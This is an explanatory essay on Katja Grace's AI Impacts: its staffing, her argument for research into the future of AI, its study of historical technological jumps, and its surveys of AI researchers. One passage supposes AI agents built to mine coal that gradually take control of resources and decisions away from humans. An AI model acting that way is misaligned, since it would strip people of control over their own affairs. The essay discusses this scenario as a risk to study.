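# Katja Grace on AI Impacts' research style and AI forecasting as a career

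## What AI Impacts is and why Grace thinks its work matters

AI Impacts is a small nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, that tries to work out what will happen as artificial intelligence reaches and passes human abilities. Katja Grace and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano founded it in 2014, according to *AI Impacts (Organisation)*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Grace is its lead researcher. She left a philosophy doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University before finishing it. She says she became interested in the dangers of AI in 2008 and in predicting AI around 2014.

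AI Impacts is both a research group and a public library. Each page of the library gives a best guess at the answer to a question about the future of AI, followed by the reasoning, and the pages on large questions draw on the pages on smaller ones. Many of the large questions concern "human-level AI", which is an ambiguous term. In a 2018 interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *How well can we actually predict the future?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Grace pointed out that a machine able to do a person's work for a billion dollars an hour is very different from one that does it for a person's wage. People often don't say which they mean, or whether the machine has to handle physical work too. AI Impacts is best known for its survey asking AI researchers about such questions, which Grace has led four times.

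### Two people, then seven, then one researcher

In that 2018 interview, Grace said AI Impacts had about two full-time staff and some contractors. The staff grew to as many as seven one summer, but was back to two in March 2022. That December, Stewart and Grace (2022) reported that the team had hired from more than 250 applicants to grow from two to seven full-time staff, and that Rick Korzekwa had taken over as director so that Grace could concentrate on research. They also reported that AI Impacts had about $662,000 in the bank, enough for five to eight months. It had lost an expected grant for that year's survey, promised by the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, when FTX collapsed. Early the next year, AI Impacts (2023) was still looking for money to last until December.

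AI Impacts has since shrunk. In late November 2026 it listed Grace as its only researcher, with two people in support roles, and had moved Korzekwa and the analysts hired in 2022 to a list of past contributors. It is now based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety organisation. Its output has also slowed, with three posts on its blog between October 2024 and the end of 2025. The project is still running, though, and by August 2026 it had published the results of its 2024 survey.

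It is less clear who directs AI Impacts. In February 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies whether people can control advanced AI models, said its senior researcher Benjamin Weinstein-Raun was also acting director of AI Impacts. AI Impacts' own November list does not include him as staff or a past contributor. By August the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode with him, *Why AI Hacking Is Becoming Hard to Control*, introduced him only as Palisade's head of research. He may have given up the post during the year, or the list may omit him.

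### Understanding and intervening

Grace explained why she works at AI Impacts in a personal essay, *Why work at AI Impacts?*, written during the hiring round of March 2022. Grace (2022) divides work on AI risk, the chance that advanced AI does catastrophic harm, into two kinds. The first is intervening, which includes technical safety research, which tries to build AI that won't cause a catastrophe, and AI governance, which tries to lower the risk through policy. The second, which she calls understanding the situation, is finding out what AI will be like and how it will affect society under different interventions. Examples include how abruptly AI will overtake people, whether humanity would be safe if AI systems were not "agentic" (did not pursue goals by their own actions), and whether anybody can describe a plausible future in which things go well.

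Grace thinks people who intervene learn a lot, but mostly about how to carry out an intervention rather than whether it would help. Somebody who tries to get rival AI labs to collaborate will find out how lab staff make decisions and how to run a good event, but even succeeding won't show them whether collaboration improves the future of AI. She allows exceptions, mainly in technical work. Mesa-optimisation, the idea that training can produce a system with an objective of its own that differs from the one its trainers set, came from an organisation mostly concerned with intervening, and she considers it a great contribution to understanding.

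Other people call this kind of work "AI strategy". Grace avoids the term because to her strategy means deciding what to do, which is like engineering. She thinks there is a whole earlier job, more like science, of finding out what the world is like. Her example is an AI arms race. A strategist may go straight to asking how bad it would be if the other side won and its values controlled the future, without first asking whether the situation is an arms race, whether countries are the right units to think about, and whether a government whose country got there first would end up putting its values into practice. She concedes that someone in enough of a hurry might have to skip those questions. She does often say "AI forecasting", and in 2022 she had no better term, but she suspects that most people take it to mean putting dates on milestones, and hardly any of her questions are about dates.

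### The argument, and how its premises stand now

Grace's fairly narrow claim is that the next person to join, if about equally good at everything, would add more by improving everybody's understanding than by joining the best existing intervention. She wasn't firm even on this, writing that she went back and forth between "better" and "almost as good", and that the important thing was for this work to be better for a large share of people.

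Grace's argument starts from the seriousness of AI risk. She thinks it plausible, though not clear, that advanced AI threatens human survival, and knows of no other risk as serious. Her concern doesn't depend on a sudden takeover. In 2018 she imagined a company building AI agents that are cleverer than people and care only about mining coal. The agents might do nothing terrible for ten years, yet still take control of resources and decisions until nobody is running things for human benefit. Unlike most work on AI risk, hers would also be valuable if the danger turned out to be small, because showing this would free many capable people to work on real problems. That seems right, but the finding would have to convince people who have built careers on the opposite view.

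She also thinks the present understanding is poor. Her evidence in 2022 came mostly from conversations. People working on AI risk told her they didn't feel they understood the situation, they disagreed about the basic scenario, and their explanations of how humanity might die out changed from person to person and year to year. Better evidence now supports her view. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of US adults and 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Some of that gap is due to the difference between insiders and the public. But when the Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign policy experts about AI in 2035, they "disagreed on almost everything", according to *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* (2026).

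Forecasters have also consistently underestimated AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts forecasting contests in which entrants underestimated AI's scores on standard tests, and experts guessed even lower. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2% to 25% within months of the test's release in November 2024.

All this supports her premise, though it doesn't show that more research would fix the problem. Since her essay, there have been several more years of forecasting work, and people still disagree about nearly everything. Either the effort is still far too small, as Grace would presumably say, or research can't settle some of these questions before events do.

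Grace's argument depends most on its next step, that better answers would change what people ought to do. Her clearest example is the question of when advanced AI will arrive. "Alignment" here means getting AI systems to pursue what people want.

| If advanced AI is this far off | Work that looks relatively better |
|---|---|
| 5 years | Planning what particular actors should do and talking to them about it; aligning systems much like today's |
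| 20 years | Slower and more basic alignment research; building a movement; ties with institutions instead of individuals |
| 100 years | Even more basic alignment research; risks from weaker AI and other nearer technologies; better general institutions for handling such risks |

Grace thinks the right response also depends on how quickly AI improves. If AI could go from human level to vastly superhuman before anyone noticed, people should look for a technical solution they can prove complete in advance, even if they are unlikely to find one. If the change takes decades, they can build systems, watch them fail, correct them and regulate them in the usual way.

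The date example shows real differences between the rows, but it also complicates her case for understanding. Research takes time to do and more time to change anyone's mind, and the five-year row leaves little time for either. The work she recommends there is mostly intervention, to begin at once. So the case for understanding is strongest if AI is some way off or if the research is quick. By late 2026, many people place themselves in the five-year row. For example, over half of the Anthropic staff whom Sacher and colleagues surveyed think that by 2030 AI will be capable of at least four-fifths of the work they do now.

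Grace's case for this work goes beyond listing decisions it might change. She says that even if someone proved that the best plan was the same for every monster that could be waiting in a dark corridor, she would still pay a lot for a light, because a person who can see will strike and dodge better. Similarly, understanding AI probably helps with the hundreds of small choices within an intervention as well as with the choice between interventions, though this is hard to measure.

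Grace argued that understanding is neglected, and guessed that between ten and a hundred times as much labour goes into intervening. She said she had not measured this carefully and did not know what the right division would be. The guess is weak evidence of neglect, because a lopsided ratio may be sensible if one piece of research can inform many interventions, and because the figure depends on whether technical work like mesa-optimisation counts as understanding or intervening. Forecasting has also grown since then, and Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, lists more than twenty staff. Whether the ratio has changed depends on how fast safety and governance work grew over the same years. Her more concrete evidence of neglect was a list of about a hundred projects that AI Impacts had written down but not done.

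Grace's last premise is that one person's year of work has a good chance of redirecting far more than a year's worth of other people's time or money. She knew of influential people who were asking for help, among them Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She had made the same point the year before in an AXRP interview, *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), saying that better answers to the large questions should often change which projects other people take on. There is less evidence that they do. In 2018 Robert Wiblin, who interviewed her for 80,000 Hours, asked whether she knew of anyone whom her first survey had persuaded to take AI risk more seriously. She wasn't sure, but said that people already trying to spread that view had found it useful to cite. That is some influence, but it doesn't quite show that the survey redirected other people's time or money,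 as her argument requires.

### "Safety work has to happen anyway"

Grace ended the essay by inviting people to tell her she was wrong, but hardly anyone did. On LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, one reader asked about internships, another wanted the library to be easier to browse, and a third thought the field lacked basic research on what separates living things and agents from everything else. None of them disputed that understanding is better than intervening. The EA Forum's entry on AI Impacts lists the essay as further reading and has no comments.

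In the 2018 interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Grace herself raised a serious objection to her work. She granted that technical safety research probably needs doing at some point whatever the forecasts turn out to be, which might be a reason to get on with it. Wiblin suggested that the world could perhaps get away without her kind of work. She replied that it could, but only by hoping to get lucky. She compared humanity to someone walking down a dark tunnel with something "iffy" at the end, not knowing whether it is a dragon or a giant pit. A few supplies are sure to be useful, but a little light would still help a lot. She added that if AI was a long way off, safety research done now might be a worse choice than other ways of improving the situation.

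Grace's table partly supports both the objection and her reply. Alignment research appears in every row, as the objection predicts, but the kind differs from row to row, and a person who trains for the wrong one may waste years. Her point about timing has held up less well, because it depends on AI being far away, which fewer people can assume in 2026 than could in 2018. The tunnel analogy is a good argument for having some light, but not for the next person carrying a lamp rather than a sword. For that, Grace relies on the premise that the work is neglected, which includes a guessed number.

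### How far the climate comparison holds

When people ask Grace whether the field is running out of things to study, she points to climate change. She considers it a less severe problem than AI and arguably easier to understand, yet a great many scientists have worked on it for decades. She writes that they did not give up after twenty "climate hobbyists" had thought about it for a bit. In the 2018 conversation, Wiblin put spending on climate prediction at hundreds of millions of dollars, while AI Impacts had two people.

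The comparison with climate science is persuasive about effort. If a problem might kill everybody, two people and some blog posts are not a serious attempt to understand it, and such an attempt can't show that understanding it is impossible. The comparison is a much weaker guide to what more effort would achieve. Climate scientists study a physical system whose basic laws they know and whose past they can measure. The course of AI depends on inventions that no one has made yet and on the decisions of companies and governments, some of whom will read the forecasts and change their plans. Climate scientists have also had decades, which AI forecasters may not have. If AI is the harder subject, as Grace says, that could mean it needs more people, or that each of them will find out less.

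Grace answers that the first steps should be easy because so few people have taken them. She told Wiblin that people forget how much they can predict because they give themselves no credit for things like the climate of Oxford in five years' time. For most of the history of computer chess, programs played within the range of human skill and improved gradually over decades, so people could see well in advance roughly when they would beat everyone. The price of computing power has also followed a fairly steady trend. When Grace looked for somebody who kept a proper record of it, she found two men on the internet, both of whom had lost interest around 2014. Gaps like that take little effort to fill. The only way to learn how many of the large questions about AI have easy parts like this is to break a few of them down.

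## Breaking a large question into small ones: the study of sudden jumps in technology

Grace told AXRP in 2021 that AI Impacts had come closest to saying something about a large question with its work on whether AI will improve suddenly at around the human level. A lot of planning depends on the answer. If one company's AI jumped far ahead of its rivals' overnight, the company might become impossible to stop, and switching the system on might be the only decision that mattered. According to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), outcomes like these arguably require a large jump on the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can).

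### From AI to syphilis

Grace can't check whether AI will make a sudden jump, so she starts by asking how common such jumps have been in technology. One in AI would be unsurprising if they are common, but if they are rare, anyone who expects one needs a reason why AI is different. The question is still too large to answer directly, so it is divided into questions about particular technologies, such as whether penicillin caused a jump in syphilis trends, an example Grace gave in 2022.

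AI Impacts starts splitting a question by listing anything that could be evidence about it. In the 2018 interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Grace gave the example of when human-level AI will arrive. AI Impacts could ask experts, as it does in its surveys, work out the trends in hardware and software and how much each matters, or extend the trend in what AI can do overall. It then makes a list for each of these, and continues until the items are projects that somebody could do. These projects can be far from AI. At the time of the interview, a colleague was working out how smart pigeons are, and Grace had forgotten what that was related to.

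AI Impacts keeps the resulting projects in a large spreadsheet. Grace told AXRP that in the last serious selection round, everyone scored the projects and then argued about the ones they disagreed on. Projects scored well if the answer might change their view of a higher-level question and somebody on the staff could do the work well. She prefers projects that add a fact, such as one about cotton gins, because people who disagree with her about AI can still use it, whereas her overall opinion is useful only to people who trust her judgement.

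The next step is a rough estimate. Grace looks for questions that a day's work and a back-of-the-envelope calculation can substantially clarify, and wants to go deeper only where it matters. For example, earlier estimates of the computing power of a human brain differed by a factor of about ten billion, partly because nobody knows what counts as a computation in a brain. AI Impacts instead counted the messages passing between neurons, and compared the result with computers' scores on a standard test of how fast they move information around. Grace told Wiblin and Harris that the brain would score between 0.18 and 6.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> on that test, about the same as the largest supercomputers of the time. That range is still wide, but it spans a factor of about 36 rather than ten billion.

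Finally, AI Impacts adds a page to its library. *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020), for example, begins with the answer that penicillin did not cause a jump of more than ten years in US deaths from syphilis, so readers who only want to know that can stop there. The page also links to spreadsheets where readers who doubt the answer can check the data.

Deaths from syphilis fell quickly, but the sharpest drop equalled only five years of progress at the earlier rate. It also came in about 1940, two years before there was enough American penicillin to treat ten people. AI Impacts calls this strange and says it may have misunderstood something. Penicillin also doesn't seem to have cured a larger share of the patients who finished their treatment. The older arsenic and bismuth treatment reportedly cured over 90% of them, but it took a year and had serious toxic effects, and perhaps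 only a quarter of patients completed it. Penicillin took about eight days. That was a huge improvement, but so was the replacement of mercury by the first arsenic drug in 1910, so penicillin probably wasn't a large jump compared with what had come just before.

### How AI Impacts found and sized the jumps

Penicillin was one of around ninety suggestions. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they came from a bounty on the website, questions on Facebook and Quora, conversations, and a Google Images search for abrupt graphs. For each technology, the researchers then looked for something to measure, and their choice depended heavily on what data they could find. They left out measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, or weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street around the time her household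 discovered the cheapest shop.

They sized each jump by the years of earlier progress it equalled:

**Size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the last value**

High-temperature superconductors show how this works. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature, and for decades the record temperature rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year. The record was 35 kelvin in 1986, and in 1987 a ceramic known as YBa<sub>2</sub>Cu<sub>3</sub>O<sub>7</sub> reached 93 kelvin. At the old rate, that gain of 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years. Subtracting the one year it took gives the 140-year jump reported in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*.

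When a measure grows exponentially, the researchers do the same calculation with growth rates. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, writes that explosives went from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power over roughly a thousand years, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, or eleven more doublings. At the earlier rate of 500 years per doubling, that jump equals 5,500 years of progress. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, which uses fuller data, gives about 7,000 years, and other assumptions about the earlier trend still give over 3,000. The finished study's results replace the estimates Grace gave in 2018, which were 6,000 years for nuclear weapons and roughly 100 for superconductors.

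AI Impacts counts a jump of at least ten years as a discontinuity and one of at least a hundred as a large discontinuity. A researcher also judges whether the jump is "robust", meaning a clear break from an established trend. Grace didn't think the argon flash, a very bright light source from 1943, was robust, even though it was about 1,000 years ahead of its trend.

The measured size of a jump depends heavily on these judgements. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison fit a steeper curve, a hyperbola, on which the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead. The choice of measure can matter even more. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the main page of the study, the Eiffel Tower is about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structures ever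 built, but 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest ones standing at the time.

### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts found at least one discontinuity in 20 of the 38 trends it studied. The opening of the April 2020 update gives the number of trends as 37, but its summary and the main page both give 38. AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities, of which 39 were large, 20 were robust and 14 were both. Some events caused jumps in several trends, so the 88 discontinuities came from 63 events. Only ten events caused a large, robust jump.

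| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
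| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa<sub>2</sub>Cu<sub>3</sub>O<sub>7</sub> | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Four of the ten are about crossing the Atlantic, and Grace has a good explanation for two of those. Passenger liners had been getting faster in small steps for about eighty years. Planes were improving more quickly, but their speed didn't count until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop, and by then they were about four times as fast as the liners. If the Wright brothers' 1903 plane had been able to fly that far, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Missiles had a similar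 threshold, because a missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at about 7,000 knots to get across at all. The first to do it was therefore bound to beat the record by hundreds of years of progress at the earlier rate. Someone watching the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted this.

Other jumps seem to have happened because somebody wanted one. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and as far as Grace can tell, its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, built it because he thought it would be good. It never filled its holds. The German army built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians, and such a gun may have been possible for some time but not worth building.

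In 2018, Grace knew of about four sudden jumps in technology, and she found it interesting that the two biggest, nuclear weapons and superconductors, both depended on a new discovery about nature. Among ten cases, only those two clearly did, so this looks much less like a rule.

Jumps were also more common in measures that people care less about. The 16 trends in "product features", such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. Nuclear weapons, for instance, were a vast jump in power per weight but probably not in power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that an early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, not counting development, while TNT cost about $10,400 a ton. One explanation, in AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, is that people search hard for improvements in the things they care about most and find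 plenty of small ones.

### What would count as a jump in AI

The same calculation gives the advance an AI model would need to count as a jump. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many AI tests into one scale. Suppose the top score on an index of this kind had been rising by 14 points a year, and a new model raised the record from 169 to 174. At that rate, the five-point gain is a little over four months of progress. AI Impacts would also subtract the time since the previous record, so the jump would be at most that large. To count as a discontinuity, the model would have to gain about 140 points, or ten years of progress, and score around 310.

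Progress can still be fast when jumps are small. A discontinuity is a single point far above the trend, but the trend can get steeper without one. Soon after the first jet-propelled car, the land speed record went from rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year to rising by 164. Yet none of the cars was ten years ahead when AI Impacts measured them against average progress across all the records. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* accepts that a discontinuous rise in AI is less likely than people once thought, but argues that many of the old arguments for one also support a fast, continuous rise.

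A ten-year threshold is sensible for bridges, but it limits the method's use for AI, where a jump worth two years of progress could catch everybody unprepared and AI Impacts wouldn't count it. Grace also noticed that 15 of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She had only looked quickly, but if the pattern is real, a jump is a warning of more fast progress to come.

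The index seems a reasonable measure of whether AI's general test performance has jumped. The earlier rate may rest on only a few years of scores, and a point near the top of the scale may represent less ability than one lower down, but neither problem is likely to turn four months of progress into ten years. The larger problem is that the index combines many skills into one number, so a model could leap ahead in one dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers, and barely move the total. Since narrow features jump more often than overall performance, a smooth index is weak evidence that each skill is improving smoothly.

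### From the base rate to AI

On its page about AGI, AI Impacts calls the base rate of large jumps "extremely low", but that depends on whether one measures jumps per year or as a share of progress. The average trend had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years, yet those jumps made up 14% of all its progress. Many of the trends include long stretches in which very little happened, and AI is not in one of those. If AI is about to make a lot of progress in a few years, the 14% seems a better guide than the yearly rate.

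Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. Sceptics can argue that even in a sample chosen to find jumps, only 12 of 38 trends had a large, robust one. AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper bound. The bound isn't strict, because AI Impacts looked at only short periods of some trends. Grace also told AXRP that it is hard to rule out a jump in some other measure of the same technology.

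Jumps may also come from sudden spending, in which case they are weaker evidence about AI, where spending is already so large that nobody could easily multiply it by a hundred in secret. AI Impacts attributes the jump from the Manhattan Project, the obvious example of such spending at about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, to the huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Its *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the American government may have spent so much because it foresaw the jump. Spending can also rise sharply without a jump, as it has in AI. Grace told Wiblin and Harris that the computing power behind headline AI systems had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, which she thought was mostly due to higher spending. Yet neither chess nor image recognition, the two AI trends in the study, had a jump of ten years. This is limited evidence, since there were only two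 trends and the one for image recognition covered only a couple of years.

The base rate is only a starting point, and AI may be a special case. AI Impacts collected the arguments that it is and answered each one.

| Why AI might jump | AI Impacts' reply |
|---|---|
| Humans achieve far more than other apes, with brains that are only somewhat larger | Evolution wasn't selecting for what humans are good at, and humans may owe their success to sharing ideas. If extra hardware pays so well, developers will already be using a lot of it |
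| AI that improves AI creates a feedback loop | Feedback loops are common, and very few run fast enough and far enough to dominate |
| Intelligence may need only one simple algorithm | People have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare |
| Once one system exists, its developers can run a huge number of copies | This is true of all software, and the copies usually replace something only slightly worse |
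| A completely new technology may start at a high level | If the new ability mattered, some broader and older measure, such as profit, would jump too |
| AlphaZero, which plays several games, may already have been a jump | AI Impacts hadn't checked, but a single case would say little about the rest of AI |
| By the time AI can do every part of a job, it will be far better than people at some parts | The same should happen whenever one process replaces another, and people can often use machines for the parts they do well before then |
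| A small technical gain may cross a threshold with a large payoff | Developers will spend more to reach it, which uses up much of the payoff |
| Becoming slightly better than people may be such a threshold | People's skills vary widely, and so does the comparison from task to task |

Several of these replies rely on jumps being rare, so they weakened when Grace concluded in 2020 that jumps were more common than she had thought. AI Impacts updated the AGI page in May 2020, a month after publishing the new counts, but kept the old statement that it had verified "around five examples". Splitting questions into linked pages is supposed to prevent this, because a new answer to a small question should change the answer to the larger one.

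The reply about feedback loops is probably the most outdated. AI Impacts wrote it when AI did hardly any AI research, so there was no loop to measure. They did say that the argument could become strong if quantitative models showed very fast growth. Grace was working on such a model in 2018, and thought much of the answer depended on how research effort turns into results. Her impression was that people had been putting more and more effort into research for only steady gains, which would slow the loop down. Evidence on how effort turns into results would now be more useful than another twenty case studies of ships and bridges.

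A popular comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is also about feedback. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, explained that the comparison refers to a single pile of nuclear material, which goes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive as someone adds more. It does not refer to the jump in the power of explosives, so the 7,000 years in the table are not evidence for or against AI behaving like the pile.

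### How projects swell

By Grace's account, the method tends to go wrong after the rough estimate. She wrote in 2022 that AI Impacts usually failed to keep projects short, although she considered long projects "a failure mode, not a goal". Investigations often grew into large clusters of pages before any were published. She found that even the most basic analysis tended to get bogged down in details, which discourages people and so slows them down further.

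The study of jumps is a good example. AI Impacts published the first version of its main page in February 2015 and was still making large changes in April 2020. Grace wrote a blog post about penicillin and syphilis the day that first version appeared, and the finished page on them is dated five years later. At the end of 2019, AI Impacts had around fifty suggestions it hadn't looked into or hadn't finished, and in April 2020 it still owed bounties to some of the people who sent them in.

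Grace tried to limit the time spent on details such as anomalies in sixteenth-century cotton export records, but suspected that the team had still spent too long on them. The question was about very large effects, so most small errors couldn't change the answer. She thought more checking might change the list of ten events by one or two, and would have been surprised if it changed by more than three. Some of the extra years of work were useful, because going from about four cases to ten changed her mind about how common jumps are.

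## Surveying AI researchers

AI Impacts also asks the people who build AI when they expect human-level AI, because the history of ships and explosives can't provide a date. Grace and John Salvatier ran the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) with three collaborators, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Their paper on it was the 16th most discussed paper of 2017 in any field. Grace repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions.

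### From 20,000 emails to one curve

For the 2016 survey, Grace and her colleagues wrote to everyone who had published the year before at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. She told Wiblin and Harris that this came to about 1,600 people, of whom 352 replied.

The 2023 survey was much larger. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. They added four more publication venues and found 20,066 email addresses. Their invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong views on AI risk. They first offered $50 to one small pilot group and nothing to another. The paid group replied much more often, so they extended the offer to everyone. They got 2,778 replies, from 15% of the working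 addresses, and as far as they knew it was the largest survey of AI researchers yet.

Grace was proudest of how her team tested the questions in 2016. They sat with AI researchers filling in a draft and asked them after each question what they thought it meant. Some had completely misunderstood. As Grace remembered it, one question was about how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI, and people answered without noticing the word "superintelligence". The team reworded the questions and retested them several times. They also spent about half a day defining human-level AI. They settled on "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition excludes advantages that come simply from being human, such as being eligible for a jury.

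Each person gets a random selection of the questions, which keeps the survey short. In 2023 each person judged four of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, which gave about 250 estimates per task. Random groups also get different wordings of the same question, so the team can see how much the wording matters.

For each milestone, a person gives three pairs of a year and a probability: perhaps a 10% chance within five years, 50% within twenty and 90% within fifty. The researchers fit a smooth curve to the three points, using a standard family of curves called gamma distributions, and then combine everybody's curves:

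**Combined chance by a given year = the average of everyone's chances for that year**

The headline date is the year in which the average of the respondents' probabilities reaches 50%. Suppose one person thinks there is a 90% chance by 2047 and another thinks there is a 10% chance. The average is 50%, so their headline date is 2047, although neither of them thinks the chance is 50%. The team averages probabilities rather than dates because some people answer "never", which counts as 100 million years in the data, and a few such answers would push an average date far into the future.

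### What the researchers answered

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 10% chance that machines can do every task | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | About 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |

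The forecast date for AI being able to do every task barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than one, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The change in the sample doesn't seem to explain this, because people who had published at the two original conferences answered much like the other respondents. But the dates for the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average. If the researchers had based their forecast for every task on forecasts for narrower ones, the two should have moved by more similar amounts. It seems more likely that their general impression of AI had changed.

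The survey also asks how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be for humanity in the long run. In 2023, respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, a median chance of 5% and a mean of 9%, and 38% of them put it at 10% or more. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Seventy per cent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016.

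In a July 2025 reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), Grace wrote that the 2024 results should be out soon. She was still promising them that October, and AI Impacts had published them by August 2026.

### One future, several dates

Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, but an even chance of doing every occupation within about 120 years. These forecasts seem inconsistent, because jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. The gap looks like a framing effect, a difference in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its substance. It has been more than sixty years in every round that the journal paper covers. Respondents in 2023 also predicted that AI research would become automatable some time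 after machines could do every task, which is impossible if AI research is a task.

Grace had no firm explanation, but she suggested to Wiblin and Harris that "tasks" might make people think of things that take five minutes, while a job like surgery involves keeping track of a larger aim for hours. The survey also made people think harder about jobs. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when the jobs of truck driver, shop assistant, surgeon and AI researcher would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. In 2023 the most common category for that answer was computing and mathematics. The respondents may be right, but they work in that field and aren't neutral judges of how hard it is to automate.

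One AI researcher had predicted the gap when Grace's team interviewed him before the first survey. He said people were taking "human level" to mean a person with no particular skills, and suggested asking about occupations because the answer would be very different. The team had tried to rule out that interpretation, but Grace said people don't read questions very carefully.

Asking for a year also gets earlier forecasts than asking for a probability. Half of the respondents say when a milestone will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half say how likely it is within, for example, 10, 20 and 40 years. The raw 2023 answers are in a reanalysis by Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*:

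| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| When will the chance reach 50%? (median) | In 20 years | In 70 years |
| How likely is it within 20 years? (median) | 30% | 2% |
| How likely is it within 40 or 50 years? (median) | 50% within 40 years | 10% within 50 years |

One randomly chosen group thought there was an even chance within 20 years, while another thought there was a 10% chance within 50. Grace guessed, without much confidence, that people like to give low probabilities whenever they can. When asked for the probability by certain years, they give low numbers for all of them. When asked for the year when the probability reaches 90%, they pick one that sounds far away, such as 50 years from now, even though they would have given a low probability for that same date. As far as she knew, earlier surveys had always asked about tasks and asked for a year, the combination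 that produces the earliest forecasts.

Adamczewski tried to combine these answers into a single forecast. He pooled the questions about tasks and occupations with equal weight, and took the median of people's curves where the original team had taken the average. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also found that the gamma curves could badly misrepresent individuals' answers. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the curve fitted to their answers put it at 99.98%. Replacing these curves with ones that pass through all three points hardly changed the combined result. Switching from the average to the median changed it a lot, and he has very low confidence that this was an improvement.

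The 2073 date therefore doesn't represent expert opinion any better than 2047 does. The reanalysis does show that the experts disagree widely. The middle half of their estimates for the chance of full automation by 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. Adamczewski also checked twenty articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for full automation, and all seven used the one for tasks. Only one of them also mentioned the much later date for occupations.

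### What Grace thinks the dates are worth

Grace said in 2018 that asking AI researchers when high-level AI will arrive is "probably pretty uninformative", and that nobody should use the answer as their main guess. The researchers disagreed so much that most of them had to be wrong. They probably gave the questions hardly any thought, since her team had aimed for a survey of about 12 minutes. And they know about AI, but not necessarily how to forecast it or what it will do to society.

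She did leave open the possibility that the average forecast was better than the individual ones. When many people guess the number of jellybeans in a jar, their errors tend to cancel out. But the framing effects are a reason to doubt that errors cancel out here, because they push a whole group in the same direction. Surveying ten times as many researchers wouldn't remove that kind of error.

Grace still thought the survey gave some evidence about timing. She expected AI researchers to notice if AI were about to arrive, so if they all say it is 50 years away, that is some evidence that it isn't three years away. The early part of the forecast curve is more useful for this than the headline date of 2047. In Adamczewski's calculation, the original method gives a 20% chance that machines can do every task by 2031. A reader who remembers only 2047 would be much more surprised by AI in 2031 than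 the researchers' combined forecast implies.

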